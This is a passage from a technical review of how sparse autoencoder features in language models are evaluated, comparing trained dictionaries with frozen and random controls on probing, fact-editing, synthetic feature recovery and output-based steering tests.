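Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 because an ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached most of its final explained variance while most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting directions. After 5% of the training steps, explained variance was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions had hardly turned. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82 and most directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting directions. They suspect that SAEs are in a "lazy" regime, in which a network fits its data through small changes to random weights and never develops new features.

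This covers only the first tenth of training. A soft-frozen decoder can turn about as far as an ordinary decoder has turned by then, so it is better described as a decoder that has to stop turning early than as a random one. The lazy-training hypothesis depends heavily on how far the directions turn in the remaining 90% of training.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* gives some support to the hypothesis. It compares SAEs trained with different random seeds and finds that, with too little training compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the decoders from different runs are barely more similar to each other than random dictionaries are. Good reconstruction early in training therefore does not show that the SAE has settled on particular directions.

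However, the lazy regime can't completely explain fully trained SAEs. Suppose two runs start from unrelated random directions and both stay within the 0.8 limit. If a latent from each run turns towards the same feature, the two will still have different random parts, so their cosine will typically be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In layer 7 of GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that 52% of latents had a partner with a cosine of at least 0.7 in nearly all other runs. Those latents must have moved much further from their starts than a soft-frozen decoder allows. This result came from a different model with a smaller dictionary, and other SAEs may be less consistent. Chanin cites a study in which only about 30% of features reappeared when researchers retrained the same SAE.

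### Probing for a concept

Korznikov and colleagues ran two more tests, neither of which uses a written explanation. Sparse probing checks whether a few latents are enough to recognize a known concept, such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review, or the language of a text. For each concept, the researchers pick the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it. They train a simple classifier on that latent, or on the best five, and compare its accuracy with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

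The table shows the results for BatchTopK dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents. The last column is for the editing test, which comes next.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
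| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matches the ordinary SAE on every measure. In the paper's headline comparison, the controls score 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the ordinary SAE, but those two scores come from different controls. The frozen decoder is the best control at probing, with 0.69, but scores only 0.55 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the ordinary SAE on editing, with 0.73, but is clearly worse at probing.

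In this test, a random dictionary benefits from its size, because the researchers choose the best of 73,728 latents for every concept. The best random direction lines up with a target more than four times as well as a typical one. Even with a frozen encoder, where training doesn't change when latents fire, a classifier using one latent keeps 62% of the ordinary dictionary's advantage over guessing. A good probing result for the best latent is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

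With five latents the differences are larger, and the best control scores between 3.0% and 7.9% below the ordinary dictionary, depending on the layer and the design. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that frozen dictionaries are less able to combine several latents that each capture part of a concept.

The headline gap of 0.03 for single latents is too small for this version of the test to measure reliably. The test uses only five datasets, and Chanin found that two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. A newer version with 113 datasets lowers that threshold to 0.004. In Chanin's tests on synthetic data, single-latent probing scores also correlated with how well an SAE had recovered the true features (rank correlation 0.70). Repeating the frozen comparison with the larger version would probably show whether the gap is real.

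### Editing a fact

The editing test, RAVEL, checks how changing the model's activations affects what it writes. For example, in the sentence "Paris is in France", the researchers encode the token "Paris" with the SAE, replace some of its latents' activations with those for "Tokyo", and put the decoded result back into the residual stream. They train a mask to select which latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

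The score is the average of two rates:

$$\text{RAVEL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation}).$$

Cause is how often an edit changes the intended fact, and isolation is how often the other facts stay the same. The score averages the two. An edit that does nothing has a cause of 0 and an isolation of 1, so it scores 0.5. An edit that turns Paris into Tokyo in every respect gets the same score, so the useful part of the scale starts at 0.5.

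This makes most of the editing results hard to use. Every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.52 at layer 19 of Gemma, and between 0.48 and 0.54 on Llama. One frozen dictionary on Llama had collapsed, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE scored well above 0.5 only at layer 12 of Gemma.

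At layer 12, the ordinary dictionary scores 0.22 above the do-nothing level of 0.5. The soft-frozen dictionary matches it, and reaches 0.78 with 320 active latents. The frozen encoder keeps about two thirds of the ordinary dictionary's advantage, and the frozen decoder keeps about a quarter. Korznikov and colleagues write that the frozen decoder "performs surprisingly well", but its gain over the do-nothing level is small. This would be expected if editing depends on the decoder, which determines what a changed latent adds to the model.

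The trained mask may explain part of the soft-frozen dictionary's success. It can pick any combination of latents, so an edit can work even if no single latent stands for a country. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, warned that editing is trivial if activations are sums of many random features and an edit may change many of them at once. Their test therefore measures how many latents an edit changes and how large the change is.

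One causal test uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". An edit removes a few latents from the activations and adds a few from another sentence, for example to change which name the model predicts. The test compares the edit's effect with the effect of replacing the entire activation vector with that of the other sentence. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a dictionary with a frozen decoder does much worse on this test than trained ones. A causal test can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones if it limits how much an edit may change.

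### Significance and sameness

Korznikov and colleagues later added significance tests. The single-latent probing and editing scores give 60 comparisons between an ordinary dictionary and a frozen one, across three layers, two designs and five frozen versions. The difference is significant in 41 of them. The other 19 are closer to a third of the total than to the "roughly a quarter" that the paper mentions. The ordinary dictionary has the higher average in all but two comparisons, which are the soft-frozen dictionaries' editing scores at layer 12.

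That is hard to square with the abstract's statement that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. "Come close" would be fairer. Where a difference is not significant, the test may have been too noisy to detect one. At layer 12, the editing score had a standard deviation of 0.049 for the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary and 0.038 for the soft-frozen one, so a true difference of a few hundredths in either direction would be easy to miss.

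### Known features in synthetic data

In the paper's other experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested directly whether SAEs find features. They generated artificial activation vectors from a known list of feature directions, trained SAEs on these vectors, and counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. In the more realistic version, a few features are common and most are rare, as seems to be true of language.

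Three of the four designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. (Matryoshka SAEs learn several nested dictionaries of different sizes.) The recovered features were all common. Common features account for much of the total variance, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well from a few of them and miss nearly all the other features.

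The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents at every token, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% and Matryoshka 0.03%. Korznikov and colleagues did not expect this and suggest that TopK's simpler mechanism is more stable on such data. Its advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where frozen TopK dictionaries again came close to the ordinary one. They take that as a sign that TopK's success is an artifact of the artificial setting. It could also mean that the tests on Gemma can't detect when an SAE has recovered more features. The synthetic data can't show whether explanation scores have this limitation, because the vectors don't come from text and there is nothing to explain.

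Low recovery figures like 9% may also depend on the training settings. On SynthSAEBench, a more elaborate synthetic benchmark with related features, Korznikov and colleagues found average cosines between true and learned features of 0.31 to 0.50 for the three weaker designs and up to 0.83 for TopK. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, including the three weaker ones, on the same benchmark with the benchmark's recommended settings. The average cosines between their learned features and the true features they were matched to ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The comparison is rough because the two averages are calculated differently.

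### How the claim changed

In the first version of the paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs "in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In a summary posted online at the time, they called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". The abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, is more careful, though the headline scores are the same. In it, they specify that three of four designs failed the synthetic test and conclude that current metrics "are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features".

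The evidence supports the later wording much better. If a partly random dictionary nearly passes a test, passing it doesn't show that an ordinary dictionary has learned what its makers hoped, though it may have. Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusion about random networks in much the same way.

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their main synthetic test assumes features occur independently, which real features probably don't, although they doubt that SAEs would do better on a harder problem. They also acknowledge that they tested only standard SAEs. They left out relatives such as transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, because it is not obvious which of their parts to randomize.

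They now propose their controls as a routine check for new SAE designs. Researchers should train all three frozen dictionaries with the new SAE's data and settings, score all four on every test they use as evidence of feature learning, and repeat this with several seeds where possible. Each control takes 12 hours, so one set takes about 36 GPU-hours. They recommend interpreting each test separately instead of giving a single pass or fail, which suits these results because each control removes something different. On explanation scores, a new SAE needs to beat the frozen encoder, and the comparison needs more than one run and more than 200 latents.

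## Tests of whether a feature does anything in the model

Explanation scores don't measure what a latent adds back into the network, so even in an ordinary SAE, a latent can score well when the later layers don't use it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the latent's activation and see what happens to the model's output.

### Patterns in the data and patterns in the model

Apollo Research gives an example of how this can happen. A network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and treats them as unrelated, but every point (*x*, *y*) in its data lies on one complicated curve. Someone studying the activations may notice the curve and conclude that the network uses it. Real data contain far more regularities than a network can learn to use. Activations are transformed versions of the input, so many of the unused regularities will still show up in them.

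An SAE can also divide information differently from the network. Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use color and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each combination, because then only one latent is active at a time instead of two. The explanation "blue squares" would get a perfect score, although nothing in the network detects blue squares.

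SAEs don't always merge features in this way. In the discussion of the post, Apollo Research described two groups of nine features, with three features from each group active at a time. Giving each feature its own latent would take 18 latents, six of them active, while giving each pair of features a latent would take 81, nine of them active. A well-tuned SAE would therefore keep the features separate, because that arrangement is sparser. But the model's later layers may still use the combined features.

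In a third example, a layer of ten neurons approximates the function *x*². Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects what the layer passes on. The activations in the other nine directions also vary with *x*, so they can look meaningful, but they are by-products of the calculation. The layer's output weights determine which direction matters, and an SAE trained on the activations does not use those weights.

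The same point came up in another forum exchange, about an imaginary network that draws animals. Its early layers reduce a request to fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE on the later layers might well find a "giraffe" latent, because people ask for giraffes. That latent would reflect how animals in the world divide into kinds rather than how the network draws them, because the later layers work with properties such as furriness and size, and would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers correctly.

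*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* claims that the features a model uses need not form a dictionary for its activations. Researchers can often read a feature off an activation vector by projecting the vector onto some direction, but this doesn't show that the vector is a sum of the features the model uses. Treating an SAE's dictionary as a list of those features requires assuming that the vector is such a sum.

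### Replies

One reply to the animal example was that language models do a huge number of different tasks, roughly one at a time. Their features would then be sparse across tasks even if many are active within a task. An SAE's latents also have to cover all the tasks, so there may not be enough for a separate latent for every animal.

A reader of the Apollo Research post suggested testing a feature by changing it in the model. If the output changes as expected, the feature is probably more than a pattern in the data. Others in the discussion agreed that this gives some evidence, but pointed out that changing a direction close to the true feature would also affect the output. A direction can therefore pass the test without being the one the model uses.

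The same reader warned that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it, though they later had doubts about this. Suppose the later layers detect "red" with the direction (1, 0) and "large" with (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) raises the reading for "red" by 1 but also raises the reading for "large" by 0.6. Changing only "red" requires adding a multiple of (0.8, −0.6). An unexpected effect might therefore come from a poorly chosen intervention rather than a false feature.

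One reader also disputed how much a wrong division matters, arguing that "red square" and "red circle" latents are still useful because adding up their effects gives the effect of "red". The authors answered that the same defense would work for raw neurons, which also contain all the information. If researchers need the later layers to work out which features the model uses, the activations alone aren't enough.

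The authors agreed that their argument was not conclusive. Their toy examples show that an SAE can find features the model doesn't use, but not how often this happens in a language model. They suggested using information from several layers, or from the weights, to look for features, but agreed that existing methods of this kind, such as transcoders, have some of the same problems.

### Swapping activations between sentences

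*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied an observational test and an intervention test to OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. The researchers began with 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8.

In the observational test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. The written sentences reveal cases where the explanation predicts that the neuron will fire but it doesn't, and the search reveals firings that the explanation does not predict.

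The explanations had low precision (0.64) and a recall of only 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0. Among the explanations paired with their own neurons, those that GPT-4 scored higher did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though all of the GPT-4 scores were between 0.8 and 1.

Some of the errors have a pattern. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and failed to fire on days that did not follow "on". Another neuron was supposed to respond to small or minor changes, but it responded about as strongly to major ones.

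The intervention test swaps a neuron's activation between two sentences. GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the concept of a year, giving it the activation it has in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. For a base sentence *b* and a source sentence *s*, the requirement is

$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big),$$

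where *M* is the model, *τ* picks out the relevant part of its output, and the subscript means that neuron *a* takes the value it had on *s*. The score is the share of sentence pairs for which this holds.

The researchers tested six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, with two tasks for each. Explanations involving these concepts covered 27% of the neurons. Individual neurons rarely change an output, so the researchers swapped groups of them. They ranked neurons by GPT-4's confidence that each one represented the concept, swapped the top few percent, and compared the effect with swapping the same number of random neurons.

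Except on numbers, the neurons GPT-4 had picked did about as well as random ones. A third group of neurons, which were highly active on the relevant words in the test sentences and less active on other words, did much better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the total effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

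This result counts against the explanations, but it isn't strong evidence that neurons often track concepts the model doesn't use. The neurons that tracked a concept best had large effects when swapped together. The explanations may have failed because their low precision meant they picked out many wrong neurons. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the third group was chosen using the same sentences as the test. These results are for neurons in a 2019 model, and SAE latents could behave differently.

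### Scoring the text a latent produces

Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score for latents and tested it on Gemma 2 9B. They cut a text off at the first token on which a latent fires, increased the latent's activation from that point on, and let the model write up to eight more tokens. They also let the model continue the text without the change.

Llama 3.1 8B acts as the scorer. It reads a continuation followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers measure how likely it finds the explanation as the next words. The score is

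$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{explanation}\mid\text{changed text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(\text{explanation}\mid\text{unchanged text})\big].$$

If the explanation "reputation" typically has a probability of 0.01 after unchanged text and 0.04 after changed text, the score is log 4, or about 1.4.

A strong enough intervention on a latent can make a model repeat one word forever, and that effect is easy to explain whatever the latent normally does. To compare latents fairly, Paulo and colleagues adjusted the intervention strength for each one until the model's next-token probabilities had shifted by a set amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

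As with fuzzing, the controls were shuffled explanations and a random SAE on the trained Gemma model. The trained SAE's latents scored higher than both controls in layer 32, especially with stronger interventions. The effects of random directions were not explainable even in late layers, where the trained latents scored best.

In layer 32, latents with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. One latent makes the model write words about reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6, because the texts that activate it have no simple description. However, the fuzzing and intervention scores are for different explanations. For fuzzing, the explainer saw texts that activate the latent, while for intervention scoring it saw the tokens that the latent made more likely. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that a good explanation of a latent's inputs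 is a bad guide to its effects.

### Describing latents by their outputs

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) scored the same description on both a feature's inputs and its outputs. One feature fires on sentences about competition in business and makes words about war more likely. A description based only on its inputs or only on its outputs would miss that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

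For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.

For the output test, the researchers hold the feature's activation at a fixed value while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think". They use three prompts and four values, which makes 12 short texts. They do the same with two other randomly chosen features. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and all three sets of texts and must pick the set that matches the description, so random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

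They compared three sources of descriptions. The first was the usual set of texts that activate the feature. The second, *vocabulary projection*, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The third, *token change*, lists the tokens whose scores change most when the feature's activation increases.

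In the main results, descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test but worse on the output test than descriptions based on the other two sources. The table shows further results for SAE latents, where the pattern on the output test is much weaker. Each cell gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the output test. The margins of error are two to three points.

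| Source of the description | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | GPT-2 small, residual stream | GPT-2 small, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56 / 50 | 44 / 44 | 40 / 34 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20 / 48 | 24 / 43 | 6 / 38 |
| Token change | 25 / 53 | 25 / 43 | 6 / 37 |
| All three combined | 63 / 52 | 60 / 47 | 50 / 37 |

The two percentages in a cell are not on the same scale. In the output test, if the judge recognizes the right set in a share *k* of cases and guesses in the rest, the pass rate is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. A score of 50% then means that the judge recognized only a quarter of the sets, and 34% means it recognized almost none. In the input test, guessing gives close to 0%, because a wrong description of a rarely active latent usually produces no activation in either group of sentences, which counts as a failure.

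Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. The best descriptions scored about 66% for latents in the residual stream but only 45% to 50% for features in the MLP layers, perhaps because an MLP layer changes the stream only gradually. Even at 66%, the judge would have recognized only about half of the sets.

They also read the input and output descriptions of 100 latents for which both kinds had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two descriptions were similar, and in 23% the output description was a more general version of the other. In another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example. In the remaining 13% the two had no clear connection.

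### Why input and output scores come apart

Depth in the network is one reason. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored 100 random latents in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. It used vocabulary projection to list 20 tokens for each latent. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how likely the highest-ranked token on the list becomes when the latent's activation goes up.

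Latents in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Latents in the last third showed the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. A latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but raising its activation does little until the model starts repeating "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it makes the model write fluently about hair.

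Arad and colleagues report that dropping latents with low output scores makes SAEs two to three times better at steering (pushing a model's output towards a concept). Only part of that gain comes from dropping latents. On a steering benchmark, the published SAE scores for two layers were 0.19 and 0.14. Arad and colleagues got 0.29 and 0.39 before dropping any latents, and 0.55 and 0.47 afterwards, so dropping them improved their own results by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

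Better descriptions of inputs help somewhat with outputs. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe a latent directly from its decoder direction. The models wrote several candidate descriptions, another model wrote texts to fit each one, and training favored the descriptions whose texts activated the latent most strongly. The researchers then ran Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input and output tests on 300 new latents from each of six layers, again with two random latents as the comparison.

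Their descriptions beat Neuronpedia's default ones by an average of 16 points on the input test and 8 on the output test. Neuronpedia's descriptions by GPT-5 beat the default ones by 13 points on the input test and 3 on the output test. So a better description of when a latent fires raises the output score much less than the input score. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, the default descriptions scored 33% on the output test, the same as guessing. The new ones scored 38%, which could still be luck with 300 latents.

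Optimizing descriptions for activation can lower their output scores. When He and colleagues raised the number of candidate descriptions per latent from two to six and then to ten, the descriptions got better at producing texts that activate the latent, but their output scores fell each time. The researchers suggest that the training favored narrower descriptions, which lost some of the latent's broader meaning.

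He and colleagues' output scores were lowest at 90% of Gemma 2 9B's depth, where the input scores stayed above 80%. Paulo and colleagues' intervention scores, by contrast, rose in later layers. The results may differ because Paulo and colleagues' explainer worked from the latent's effects, while He and colleagues rewarded descriptions of its inputs. A latent in a late layer can have a simple effect that a description of its inputs doesn't mention, like the latent that makes the model write about hair.

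### Whether an artifact could pass

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls output-based tests the most rigorous way to evaluate a description. But whether these tests can separate real features from artifacts depends on the controls researchers use.

Random directions are a concern because adding almost any direction will change the output if the change is large enough. Near the end of the network, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the residual stream with that token's vector, so a random direction raises some scores and lowers others. With 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the largest increase is about 4.5 standard deviations of the score changes. If the standard deviation is 2, the largest increase is 9, which makes that token about 8,000 times as likely relative to one whose score didn't change.

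A description that lists the tokens a random direction happens to promote most would be correct, even though the direction means nothing. The output score that Arad and colleagues use is therefore a poor test for artifacts in late layers, because it takes its list of tokens from the same direction it tests. Intervention scoring is safer because it limits the strength of the intervention and needs a short phrase that fits the effect. Such a phrase is hard to find for a random direction, since the tokens it promotes usually have nothing in common.

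*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also used random directions, in an image-processing network. A language model explained 1,000 SAE latents from the effects of activating them, and its explanations had an average AUROC of 0.69. When random directions of the same length replaced the latents' own, the AUROC fell to 0.44. The score measures how well an explanation predicts the real latent's activity, so the drop shows that the explanations depend on the latent's direction. Random directions could still have explainable effects of their own, which this score would not measure.

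A random network might pass an output test even though it doesn't write meaningful text. In Bricken and colleagues' shuffled network, explanations didn't help in guessing which tokens a latent promotes, but this may depend on the network's design. GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use the same table of vectors to read tokens in and to score the next one. In an untrained network of this kind, a latent that detects "trainers" would probably have a decoder direction close to that word's vector, so raising its activation would make the model write "trainers" more often. A judge could then match the explanation to the text, although the network had learned nothing.

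The table lists the controls that researchers have run on tests of this kind.

| Test | Control | Result for the control |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing which tokens a latent promotes (Bricken and colleagues) | Network with shuffled weights | Same as guessing |
| Swapping activations (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*) | Random neurons | About equal to the explained neurons, except for numbers |
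| Intervention score (Paulo and colleagues) | Random directions; shuffled explanations | Lower than for the trained SAE |
| Explaining image features by steering (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*) | Random directions | Near or below guessing |
| Editing facts (Korznikov and colleagues) | Frozen dictionaries | Depends on which part is frozen |

Gur-Arieh et al. and He et al. compared each latent only with other latents. Their test measures whether a description fits one latent better than the others, but a dictionary of random directions might pass it too. The score in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has a similar gap. Its judge compares text generated with a latent's activation turned up to text generated with it removed. No one seems to have run the output test or intervention scoring on a frozen dictionary or a random network.

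Failing an output test is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested latents that had already shown some effect on the output and raised their activations step by step. In a 9-billion-weight model, 2.7% of the latents tested in layer 20 and 46% of those in layer 36 never reached the chosen level of steering. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for latents that represent a given concept, such as Portuguese. Many of the latents they chose fired much more on texts that matched the concept than on others, but only a few reliably changed what the model wrote.

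The result also depends on the prompts. A latent that tracks open brackets in code may have no visible effect on a sentence that begins with "I think". Paulo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by starting from texts on which the latent fires. Another advantage of swapping activations between sentences is that the neuron only takes values it has on other text. Holding a latent at an unusually high value shows what the model would do in a state it may never otherwise reach.

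A frozen-decoder dictionary would be a good next test case because its latents add random directions to the network. If descriptions of these latents' inputs did as well on the output test as descriptions of ordinary latents, the test would be failing to distinguish learned directions from random ones.
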